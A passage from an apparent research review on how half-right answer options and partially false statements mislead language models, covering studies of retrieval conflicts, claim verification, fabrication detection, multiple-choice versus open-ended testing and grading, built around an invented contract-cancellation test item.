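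Ghaffari and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using 300 short records and questions with definite answers. One question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character from a series of fantasy novels. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 88.9% correctly when every other record had the same format but named a clearly different character, compared with 100% when the other records were about unrelated objects. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 96.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Records about characters with the same surname were less harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered all of those questions correctly. About a third of the calls to Claude Sonnet 4 failed for technical reasons, so its results may not be representative.

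GPT-4.1 made two mistakes in the same-format test, and both times it cited the correct record but gave the wrong answer. Both responses fit the half-right pattern, though two cases can't establish much.

Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in two small models, but only when the input contained unrelated sentences. Gemma 3 4B answered every question in those trials correctly. For the near-copies and the 300 records, the researchers recorded only the answers, so the role of attention in those cases is inferred.

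The wage questions suggest that similarity can't be the whole explanation. The gold passage and the false passage differ only in the amount, so they should compete almost equally, and a small advantage for whichever comes first could decide the outcome. That would fit the order effect. But the out-of-scope passage differs from the gold passage only in the year and the amount, and it rarely misled a model that had both. A one-digit difference in the date was usually enough for the model to choose correctly. Competition may still make errors more likely when two passages differ only in the answer.

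### Longer reasoning and newer models

A model that reasons before it answers could compare the dates, detect a contradiction and choose which passage to use. *Lost in the Noise* offers some evidence on whether this happens. It adds three kinds of unhelpful material to 11 existing tests: random documents, random chat histories, and text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The last kind usually lowered scores the most, even for models that reason at length. On MuSiQue, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3% to 37.4%, gpt-oss-120b's from 85.0% to 64.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 80.0% to 67.2%.

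The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the fall in one small model's harmonic mean, a type of average that a single very low score can pull down sharply. This model scored 0.8% on one of the 11 tests. Its ordinary average fell by about 45%, which is still a large drop.

The models also reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the added text was more similar to the question. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since confusing material could make a model both think longer and fail more often, and the model might have done even worse if it had stopped sooner. In one test with irrelevant sentences added to simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking paid much more attention to those sentences when it answered incorrectly. The test measured attention directly, but it showed only a correlation between attention and errors, and the added sentences were irrelevant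 rather than false.

A better test would give the same model the same conflicting passages with its reasoning mode on and then off. This would be straightforward with the Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues used, which have this switch. Wang and colleagues say that reasoning models and larger proprietary models remain to be tested. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help check the questions but didn't test either model. The most recent models that Yun and colleagues tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

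Results from smaller models are a poor guide to how newer ones would do. Among the three Qwen3 models, the larger two chose the lure almost twice as often as the smallest when the false passage came first. But the largest model was only four times the size of the smallest, and none could reason before answering. A much stronger model might notice the contradiction and point it out, if the test allowed answers longer than a single letter.

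## Why a statement with one false part can pass as a whole

Option B correctly says that the wholesaler had a contract with Halden and cancelled it in June, but it gives the wrong reason. A strict reader rejects the option for that one error, but a reader who judges it by its overall fit with the documents may accept it.

### The parts and the link between them

*Atomic-SNLI* (2026) breaks a statement into minimal facts and counts the statement as following from a text only if every fact does. A single contradicted fact makes the whole statement contradict the text.

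A list of facts can leave out how they are connected, though. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *MEMORY IS A DERIVATION*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". This needs evidence of the move and of the job, and also evidence that the job caused the move. They call each such requirement an obligation. For a statement *m* and evidence *E*, their rule is

Y(*m*, *E*) = 1 if *E* supports every obligation in *m*, and 0 otherwise.

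Option B contains three claims: the wholesaler cancelled the Halden contract in June, Halden had raised its prices, and the price rise was the reason for the cancellation. The letter supports the first claim. No document mentions a price rise, and the memo contradicts the third claim by ruling out any other reason for the cancellation. If an invoice showed that Halden had raised its prices that spring, two of the three claims would have support, but option B would be just as wrong.

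### A score that adds up the parts

Now suppose a model is less strict. It scores each part of a statement from 0 to 1 for how well the documents support it, then averages the scores. Say the invented reason gets 0.05, while the correct name and date get 0.99 each.

| Statement | Average score | Highest possible probability that all of it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The reason was a price rise | 0.05 | 0.05 |
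| The Halden contract, because of a price rise | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| The Halden contract, cancelled on 30 June, because of a price rise | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The last column treats the scores as probabilities. A combination can't be more probable than its least probable part, so adding true parts never raises that limit, but it does raise the average. A model that accepted any average above 0.5 would reject the price rise on its own and accept it once the name was attached.

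The correct name alone scores 0.99. Adding the invented reason lowers the average score of the parts to 0.52 but raises their sum to 1.04, because even a poorly supported part gets a small positive score.

Neither score would rank option B above option A when the model has both documents, because both options give the same name and the memo supports A's reason. Adding up parts can therefore explain why a model accepts B when it evaluates it alone, but not why it would choose B over A.

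### Captions with one false addition

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* reports that adding a false detail to a caption can raise its similarity score with an image. The paper tests embedding models, not language models answering questions. An embedding model such as CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they align. It doesn't generate text or reason in steps.

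The researchers used a language model to split existing photo captions into things, such as "brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn". The model then changed one element at a time to write false variants, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". For each test case, the researchers took one thing from a caption as a short, true description and added a false variant of another part, so that in one example "log" became "log and zebras". Two other models screened the candidates against the images, and the researchers then checked them by hand and kept 1,437 comparisons.

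The table shows how often three models scored the short, true description higher in the 509 comparisons from the main set. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Model | All additions | False thing added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP, trained with scrambled captions | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP, trained with false variants of caption parts | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

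CLIP preferred the false description about two thirds of the time, and did worst on relations. Part of the reason is probably that the researchers built those cases by changing the relation or swapping the roles, so the added words usually name things that are in the picture. "Elephants away from the log" is false of a photograph of elephants standing near the log, but the photograph does contain elephants. CLIP seems to raise its score more for the correct objects than it lowers it for the false relation.

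CLIP might also rank captions higher simply because they are longer. To test this, the researchers added a longer, correct description and counted how often a model ranked it first, the short one second and the false one last. CLIP produced this order in 18.9% of cases and CS-CLIP in 58.2%. A bias towards short captions can't alone explain CS-CLIP's result, though a bias towards long ones may still account for some of CLIP's errors.

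CS-CLIP learned from whole captions and from fragments, each paired with its false variant. The false variants mattered most, since the same training without them reached only 47.7%. When the researchers put the false variants into whole captions instead of fragments, accuracy on relations was 82.7%, slightly higher than CS-CLIP's. However, CS-CLIP's overall accuracy dropped to 67.2% when a different language model wrote the false additions, and its average accuracy at ordinary image classification was 59.9%, compared with 63.6% for CLIP.

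CLIP's error rate shows that a score trained to match whole descriptions doesn't necessarily penalise a false part. It can't be used to estimate how often a language model would choose option B, because a language model, unlike an embedding model, can compare the wording of B with the wording of the memo.

### A true part that stands out

*When Verification Fails* (2026) tests something closer to option B, using models that check claims against evidence. In each of its false claims, the evidence supports a prominent part and contradicts a less prominent one, so a checker that looked only at the prominent part would accept the claim. Models from several families and sizes did consistently worse on these claims than on claims with a single false requirement, and the paper concludes that they check the prominent part by default.

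Some of the decline may have another cause. In the harder claims, the model can detect the false part only by combining several pieces of evidence, which is difficult even without a true part to distract from it. Option B has both features, since the name stands out and the reader needs both documents to reject the reason.

### Plausible facts and an unsupported combination

Liu and Zhao studied the links between parts of a statement in the memory of AI agents. These agents save short notes about past conversations and rely on them later, so a false note can cause errors long after the conversation. In one unedited case, the history recorded that a user named Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. The saved note described her as already building the academy with her network's support.

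Such notes are hard to filter out. Of 391 real notes, 78 were unsupported or contradicted by the history, and three checking models accepted between 59% and 90% of those 78, depending on the model and the checking method.

To isolate the cause, Liu and Zhao built 70 families of test cases. Each family had a valid and an invalid note, and the relevant evidence was either in one place or spread over several passages. They padded all versions to a similar length with unrelated conversation. When the note was invalid and the evidence was spread out, the passages contained individually plausible facts but nothing to support the relation the note drew between them. Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected only 8.6% of these notes when it judged each as a whole, and 11.4% when the prompt set out the obligations.

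Valid notes often depend on evidence from several conversations, but several plausible facts can also make an unsupported combination harder to reject. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. One likely reason is that a single passage often shows whether two facts are connected. When the facts are far apart, the checker has to infer the connection, even for a valid note. A checker that infers true connections may also infer false ones.

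They then changed the evidence for 69 of the families. The table gives the share of notes that Qwen accepted under two of their checking methods:

| Note and evidence | Judged as a whole | Judged by obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid note, evidence intact | 98.6% | 100% |
| Valid note, all sufficient support for the relation removed | 11.6% | 0% |
| Originally valid note, explicit correction added | 1.4% | 0% |
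| Invalid note, plausible facts present | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Same invalid note, irrelevant text in place of those facts | 10.1% | 0% |

The irrelevant text had the same length and position as the facts it replaced, so the drop from 88.4% came from the plausible facts themselves, not from long inputs or distant passages. This is roughly what we would expect from an additive score, because the facts support the parts of the note and the missing link lowers its score only slightly. But irrelevant text removes both the support for the parts and any hint of a link, so the last row is a much easier test than the one above it.

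The row with the explicit correction is the most relevant to the contract item, because the memo rules out any other reason. Given a comparable correction, Qwen wrongly accepted one note in 69 when it judged each note as a whole. Gemma-4-31B's error rate was between 4.3% and 14.5%, depending on the method. The paradox is therefore more dangerous in archives that leave a reason open than in those that rule out the wrong one.

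The size of the effect also depends on the model. Qwen was generally lenient and accepted 77% to 85% of the unsupported real notes. When the models judged whole notes in a separate set of 512, Qwen caught 60.8% of the unsupported relations and Gemma caught 93.7%. Checking the facts separately, without the links, caught 16.5% with Qwen and none with Gemma.

Adding true details doesn't always make these models more likely to accept a statement. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to confirm four more true details, its acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, even though the notes had not changed. An additive score therefore describes some judgements at best and is not a general theory of how models make them.

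### One wrong word in a medical answer

If true surroundings are enough to hide a false part, models should struggle to spot one wrong word in an otherwise correct answer, even when they have the right source. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 646 pairs of medical answers. In one pair, the true answer reports increased mortality in people with head injuries, and the fabricated one changes "with" to "without". A model wrote both versions, so the writing style doesn't reveal which is false.

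The models labelled one answer at a time as true or fabricated. The score is macro F1, which averages a model's performance on true answers and on fabricated ones. Labelling at random would score about 50%, and giving every answer the same label would score 33.3%.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| Passage found by a search program | 89.5% | 68.2% |
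| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

The paper's headline contrast between 91% and 35% combines the two models. GPT-4o fell from 91.3% to 47.2%, and Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 35.0%.

GPT-4o usually noticed the false word when it was given the correct passage, even though the text around that word was accurate. It scored lower without evidence, but the gap may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o also wrote the fabrications and helped select them. Acting as a judge, it kept only those it wrongly preferred to the true answer. Reviewers with biomedical training also confirmed only 85.8% of 120 sampled fabrications as real errors. Most of the others were claims that the source neither stated nor contradicted. These flaws can't explain the high score with the correct passage.

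The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the distributed-evidence paradox. A medical passage usually gives the correct dose or the correct group of patients, so the false word contradicts something in the text. In Liu and Zhao's invalid notes, the passages lack the connection. The contract item falls between these two cases because the memo gives the true reason, as a medical passage would, but the reader must first work out from the letter that the memo is about Halden.

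Overlap with the source still matters a little. One detector caught 76.5% of changed numbers but only 58.8% of changes such as "with" to "without", which leave all the important words matching the passage.

Kwok and colleagues say scores are low with a wrong passage because the detector relies on the passage and is misled. That may be only part of the explanation. Their wrong passages shared very little wording with the questions, so most were probably off the subject and supported neither version of the answer. A detector that checked for support would then label every answer fabricated and score 33.3%, close to Qwen's 35.0%. It would be wrong to treat a lack of support as proof that an answer is false, but the test had no label for cases the passage doesn't settle.

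### The conjunction fallacy

People, too, can find a statement more convincing after someone adds to it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is. Some psychologists have since objected that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case fewer of the answers are mistakes.

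Their experiments with causes resemble the contract item more closely. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. For another group, the age belonged to a different man, which removed the connection between age and illness, and the rate fell to 29%. In a further experiment, students ranked it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee when the statement included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer can make a case seem stronger in the same way by guessing at a motive, although each added guess can only lower the case's probability. Similarly, adding "because the haulier had raised its prices" may make the cancellation easier to believe.

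The contract item resembles the Linda problem only in part. Nothing in the description of Linda makes the added detail false, and the mistake is to judge a whole more probable than one of its parts. In the contract item, no option is part of another, so a model can prefer B to A without breaking any rule of probability. B may well be more probable than A if the model has only the letter. If it also has the memo, choosing B is wrong because B contradicts the evidence.

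Tversky and Kahneman also rejected the idea that people add up or average the parts. Students rated "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less likely to be true of a man than either half alone, because the halves clash. The judgement depends on how the parts fit together, so no fixed formula applied to their separate scores can account for it. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that averaging might explain some errors, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers.

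At least one AI model commits the fallacy in the strict sense. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, which chooses between options and returns probabilities instead of writing text. Jev answered the well-known version of the problem correctly in all 500 attempts and an adapted version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers. This suggests that success on a famous puzzle is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. Across 30 further scenarios, Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine, so the 54% depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

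Jev had no documents to consult, so its errors don't show what a model would do with the letter and the memo. The contract item could test for the fallacy directly if the examiner supplied only the letter and asked whether it was more probable that the wholesaler cancelled the Halden contract or that it did so because of a price rise.

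## Multiple-choice and open-ended tests compared

Someone searching the wholesaler's archive would usually ask an open question, such as why the Halden contract ended. A multiple-choice test measures whether the model accepts the invented price rise when it is offered as an option, while an open-ended test measures whether the model makes up a reason by itself. The multiple-choice test is needed to support the claim that half-right distractors still work under full context, but the open-ended test is more relevant to the risk for people who use such systems.

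### The same questions in both formats

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEye*, wrote 371 questions about long conversations with images, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. In one test, GPT-5.4 mini received only the gold evidence. GPT-5.2 graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 1, shown here as percentages:

| What the question requires | Questions | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing | Open-ended |
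|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 113 | 85.6% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Linking several pieces | 198 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 60.1% |
| Working out the current state after changes | 60 | 69.6% | 59.5% | 55.8% |
| All questions | 371 | 71.1% | 61.5% | 61.6% |

The correction for guessing assumes that a model picks at random among the four options when it doesn't know the answer, so it estimates the share of answers the model knows as (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.

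Guo and colleagues prefer the open-ended score because answer options can hide failures of reasoning. In the table, questions about changed facts score higher than linking questions on the multiple-choice test but lower on the open-ended one, which fits that view. However, the overall gap of almost ten points between the two formats disappears after correcting for lucky guesses. A sizeable gap remains only for questions that need one piece of evidence, and on linking questions the open-ended score is higher. Partial credit may explain some of that, since the grader can award 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

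Answer options can also help a model beyond allowing lucky guesses. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 question sets. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their open-ended results. An examiner can limit this advantage by having the model commit to an answer before it sees the options.

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both multiple-choice and open-ended formats for questions about figures from cell biology papers. The two formats ranked 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.964. Much of that agreement comes from the proprietary models beating the small open-weight ones in both formats. Among the four proprietary models, the correlation was only 0.208. On individual questions, a model sometimes picked the correct option but wrote an explanation that contradicted it, and sometimes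 wrote the right answer but chose an option that reversed the effect.

That second kind of case is the most useful for studying half-right distractors. If a model gives the lapsed certificate as the reason when it answers freely, but chooses the price rise from a list, the option has probably misled it. The comparison requires asking the same questions in both formats. The gap between the commands and the multiple-choice questions in SMMBench can't be used for this, because those were different tasks.

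### A balanced set of options

The choice of distractors determines which part of the answer an item tests. Here are three ways to write the contract item, with the correct option first:

| Set | Options | Clue in the options |
|---|---|---|
| Same name throughout | Halden, certificate; Halden, prices; Halden, late deliveries; Halden, damaged goods | Every option names the right contract |
| One change each | Halden, certificate; Halden, prices; Halden, late deliveries; Orrin, certificate | The correct option joins the most common name to the most common reason |
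| Two by two | Halden, certificate; Halden, prices; Orrin, certificate; Orrin, prices | None from counting, since each name and each reason appears twice |

If every distractor names Halden, a model can get the identifier from the options and answer from the memo alone, so the item no longer tests whether the model connected the two documents. Adding one option about Orrin makes the name matter, but it also lets a model find the correct option by counting. The two-by-two set, which the contract item has used from the start, removes both clues.

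It doesn't remove the clue that a price rise is the more typical reason. To address this, the examiner can keep the options the same and write four versions of the archive, each making a different option correct. Any strategy that ignores the documents will then average exactly 25% across the four versions. The examiner can also measure how much typicality matters by comparing how often a model wrongly chooses the price rise when the certificate was the reason with how often it makes the opposite mistake.

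The order of the options needs balancing too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) cites work that found a preference for particular option letters across 20 models. Guo and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time.

### Tests without the evidence

An options-only baseline measures how well a model does when it sees the options but neither the question nor the documents. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, when the model sees neither the image nor the question. Random guessing would score 10%. Models seem to find the right answer from the options alone even more easily when a language model wrote the options.

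*Answer Matching* acknowledges that a high score on this baseline doesn't prove that a model takes the same shortcut when it has the documents. But *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models' written reasoning on complete questions often used the same strategies as when they had only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) adds a useful check by asking the model to guess the missing question. The contract options would fail that check, since anyone can tell that the question is about which contract ended and why. Failing it does no harm as long as the guess doesn't also give away the answer.

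A second baseline gives the model the question and the options but no documents. On a sample of 300 questions from *OMNIVCBENCH*, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the figure and 34.7% without it. Random guessing among the six options would score 16.7%. The questions came from published papers, so the model may have remembered some of the findings.

*HiddenPathQA* controls for memory by replacing the names of people, drugs and other entities with meaningless placeholders. Without the database, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini answered 64% to 69% of the original questions correctly, but only 23% to 26% of those with placeholders. Always choosing the most common answer letter would score 26%. Given the chain of facts that leads to the answer, the models scored 96.5% and 97.9% on the original questions, and 91.7% and 90.1% with placeholders. These models therefore rarely chose a plausible wrong option when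 they had the evidence, even when they couldn't rely on memory.

Some published filters for these shortcuts are lenient. Guo and colleagues flagged a question only if two models both answered it correctly from the question and options in all four orders. This filter would not flag a question that one model got right every time and the other got right three times out of four.

### Declining to answer and confidence

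The contract item should also have an option E, "The documents do not settle this". E has to be correct for some items, for example when the archive contains only the letter, or a model could learn to ignore it. *HiddenPathQA* has a similar fixed option, "None", which is correct for some questions because the researchers removed the right answer from the list. But "None" means that the answer is not among the options, while E means that the evidence doesn't determine one. The minimum-wage questions in MISLEADQA had an option like E, "Insufficient information". When a model has both the letter and the memo, choosing E is overly cautious, and the examiner should count it separately from choosing a distractor.

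Models seldom decline once they see a list of answers without such an option. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models factual questions from memory, with and without four options, and had them state their confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so zero is perfect. Each cell gives the result without options, then with them:

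| Model and question set | Correct | Calibration error | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 7.9% → 0.02% |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 6.8% → 0.02% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimpleQA | 5.5% → 45.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 33.3% → 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% → 95.6% | 0.071 → 0.083 | 0.2% → 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% → 95.4% | 0.025 → 0.048 | 0.4% → 0% |

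Showing the options improved calibration in most cases, though calibration got slightly worse for the two strongest models on the easy questions. Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. But these models don't seem to have become much less confident. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. For GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, that is about 83% without options and 79% with them. Its accuracy rose by 39 points because the right answer was among the options, and this closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. These are old models and they had no documents to check, so the result is weak evidence that seeing the price rise beside the lapsed certificate would make a model more careful.

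### Which wrong option a model chooses

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 200 items like the contract item in the gold-only condition, with two-by-two options, and gets 170 right. Its 30 errors are as follows:

| Option chosen | Observed | Expected from an even split | (Observed − expected)² / expected | Expected if errors on the name and the reason are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
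| Half-right (right name, invented reason) | 22 | 10 | 14.4 | 24 |
| Swapped (wrong name, right reason) | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Wholly wrong | 3 | 10 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 21.8 | 32 |

The fourth column adds up to the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the errors depart from an even split. With three categories, the test has two degrees of freedom. If errors were equally likely to fall in each category, a value of at least 21.8 would occur about once in 54,000 tests. The model is therefore not just guessing blindly among the options when it can't work out an answer.

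The test doesn't prove that the right name makes the invented reason more tempting. The model got the name wrong in 8 of the 200 items (4%) and the reason wrong in 25 (12.5%). If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the expected counts would be 200 × 0.96 × 0.125 = 24 half-right answers, 7 swapped and 1 wholly wrong, which are close to the actual counts. Nearly the same pattern would appear if the reason were simply three times as hard to get right as the name.

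The examiner could test whether the name matters by offering the reasons without a contract attached and seeing whether the model chooses the price rise less often. Replacing the price rise with a less typical false reason would show how much plausibility matters. The sample is also small, so although 22 out of 30 is 73%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%. That range assumes the items are unrelated, and ten rewordings of the same 20 items would give a much less certain result.

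### Benchmarks that count wrong choices

A few benchmarks report which wrong options people or models choose. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, marks one distractor in each question as the tempting one and applies the same chi-square test. The models' errors were spread roughly evenly over the three wrong options, while people's errors leaned towards the marked one, so a distractor that tempts people may not tempt a model. In *DialToM* (2026), a test about predicting conversations, people who answered wrongly also tended to choose the same distractor.

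*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, includes a type of wrong answer closer to the half-right kind. Its question writers marked these answers in advance as "partially valid". When the test compared the probabilities a model gave each answer, these ranked above the true answer about two thirds of the time. But language models wrote most of them, and other answers written by language models were also among the stronger distractors, so the effect may come partly from who wrote the answers.

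Some questions in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of nonverbal social reasoning, had one distractor written by a human expert and two written by a language model. The 17 models tested chose the expert's distractor in 22.1% of 7,645 wrong answers and each of the language model's distractors in an average of 39.0%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a distractor's strength in the same way, as its share of a model's wrong answers. This measure is relative, so a distractor can account for every wrong answer to a question that the model almost never gets wrong.

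*EpiQAL* (2026) comes closest to providing the count needed for the contract item. It sorts the distractors in one set of epidemiology questions into four types and calculates a "deception rate" for each from the choices of 14 models. One type applies a correct fact to the wrong entity, like option C. Another takes a correct fact from the wrong context, and a third uses the wrong measurement. The fourth is a near miss, worded like the answer but different in a critical detail. A near miss can be half-right, but it doesn't have to contain an invented detail about the right thing. None of these benchmarks isolates the half-right distractor and compares it with swapped and wholly wrong ones.

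### How the method of writing distractors changes the score

The same question can be easy or hard depending on how its wrong options are written. For *OMNIVCBENCH*, three models first answered each question 12 times in free text, and a judge model picked out the poor answers. Another model rewrote these to match the correct answer in length and style, and a reviewer selected five. Three cell biologists then had to approve the finished question.

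For comparison, three models each wrote five distractors directly for 300 of the questions, from only the question and the correct answer. GPT-5.6-sol answered every version:

| Source of the distractors | Correct |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's full procedure | 57.3% |
| Grok 4.6, directly | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, directly | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, directly | 95.3% |

A further experiment suggests that most of the extra difficulty comes from rewriting, screening and approving the distractors rather than from basing them on real errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received the figure and its accompanying text, and wrote one set of distractors from scratch and another based on the collected errors. GPT-5.6-sol scored 93.7% on the first set and 90.0% on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

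Some of the gap may also come from options that are not clearly wrong. The gap was widest on questions that ask for a hypothesis, where GPT-5.6-sol scored 39.5% with the benchmark's distractors and at least 90.7% with the others. The same figure can support several reasonable hypotheses. Three biologists who took the 300-question test scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%, and all three did worst on the hypothesis questions. An error rate for half-right distractors therefore means little unless readers know who wrote the distractors and how the examiners confirmed that they were false.

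### Comparing two answers and judging one

A multiple-choice test shows the model the true reason next to the invented one, but Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) found in *ReFACT* that this often doesn't make the invention easier to spot. They took 1,001 answers from a science forum and had a model negate a sentence in each or replace a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". People checked that the altered answers were plausible but false. Nine models, working without source documents, then either judged a single answer or compared the original with the altered version. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks.

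| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 52% |

The other three models were close to 50% on both tasks. Wang and colleagues emphasise a larger drop for GPT-4o, from 0.67 to 0.53, in the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, but they seem to have calculated the two scores differently. Gemma 3 12B has an accuracy of 71% on pairs but an F1 score of 0.48 for both kinds of answer, which is impossible in a simple two-way choice. Accuracy is the safer comparison, and it fell for six of the nine models.

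Even a small drop is surprising. Suppose a model gave each answer a plausibility score with the same amount of random, normally distributed noise, and called the lower-scoring answer in each pair false. If it judged single answers with 67% accuracy, it should get about 73% of pairs right. GPT-4o got 60%. One possible cause is a preference for either the first or the second answer shown, which would affect comparisons but not single judgements.

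The test resembles asking a model to choose between options A and B without the letter or the memo. A model with the documents could check each reason against the text instead of relying on memory, so the result may not carry over. Wang and colleagues also conclude that their findings cast doubt on language models as graders. That goes too far for graders that receive a reference answer, because the models in the test weren't told which answer was the original.

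### Grading half-right answers in free text

Half-right answers also cause problems in open-ended tests, where automatic grading can score them above correct answers. One common score is twice the number of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. Suppose the reference is "The wholesaler cancelled the Halden contract because the refrigeration certificate had lapsed". The half-right answer "The wholesaler cancelled the Halden contract because the haulier had raised its prices" shares nine words with it and scores 18/25, or 0.72. The correct answer "Halden, whose refrigeration certificate had lapsed" shares five words and scores 10/18, or 0.56.

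Grading answers by meaning instead of wording doesn't necessarily help. In another part of *ReFACT*, models had to replace a false term with the right one, and the best model, GPT-4o, matched the original term only 28% of the time. Several models still scored above 0.85 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Wang and colleagues left BERTScore out of their main results because it gave wrong answers high scores.

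A language model can grade more sensibly, but its instructions may not make clear what score a half-right answer deserves. Under the *MemEye* instructions, an answer with a hallucination gets 0, one with "major wrong associations" gets 0.25, and one that captures the main entity but misses important qualifiers gets 0.5. "Halden, because of a price rise" could reasonably receive any of these scores. To check the grader, Guo and colleagues had one person accept or reject 72 answers and counted any model score of at least 0.5 as acceptance. Excluding one borderline case, the person and the model agreed on 69 of 71 answers. This supports the grader's decisions to accept or reject, but not its choice of intermediate scores, which half-right answers are likely to receive.

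The judge in *OMNIVCBENCH* is stricter in one respect. On questions about what a figure shows, it can give an answer no more than 2 out of 5 for correctness if a key number, direction or entity is wrong. But the main results use the overall score, which the judge sets separately and without this limit. Other judges are lenient by design. The one in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* was instructed to grade generously and might well accept the price rise.

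Marking the whole answer as simply right or wrong would stop half-right answers from earning credit, but it would also hide how they differ from other errors. Grading each part separately avoids both problems. *SoK* (2026), which is about grading legal exams, proposes yes-or-no criteria tied to content that a grader can check. The examiner defines the most serious errors in advance, and a program calculates the total. For the contract item, four yes-or-no questions are enough:

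| Names Halden | Names another contract | Gives the lapsed certificate as a reason | Gives another reason | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Correct |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Half-right |
| Yes | No | No | No | Incomplete |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Swapped |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Wholly wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Correct, with an invention |

The grader answers the four questions and a program assigns the category, so a fluent answer can't earn extra credit for its style. An answer such as "the certificate had lapsed and prices had gone up" gets its own category, because a multiple-choice test has no equivalent and a lenient grader would probably call it correct. Before relying on the grader, the examiner can replace the reasons in some correct answers with invented ones and count how many the grader still marks correct.

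## Ways to reduce the errors

The remedy for a half-right error depends on what went wrong. If the search missed the memo, the system needs a better search. If the model had the memo but never compared the reason with it, the system needs a step that makes that comparison. If a second memo wrongly gives prices as the reason, the system has to determine which memo is correct. Researchers have tested remedies for all of these problems, but mostly with open-ended questions and never with half-right distractors specifically.

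### Listing what the question requires

The contract question has two requirements: which contract ended in June, and why. A search that uses the whole question every time may keep returning letters about delivery contracts. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, built a system called ExecutionRAG that keeps a list of requirements and searches for them one at a time. On the contract question it would work roughly like this:

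1. The system searches with the whole question and finds the letter.
2. A language model reads the question and the letter, and lists the two requirements.
3. The model marks the contract as resolved and records the letter as its evidence.
4. The system searches for the reason. The new query combines the original question, the open requirement and a note of what is still missing, so it can mention a haulier whose contract ended on 30 June. Those words match the memo.
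5. The model marks the reason as resolved and records the memo.
6. Nothing is open any more, so the model answers. If it runs out of searches first, it gives a partial answer and says which requirements lack support.

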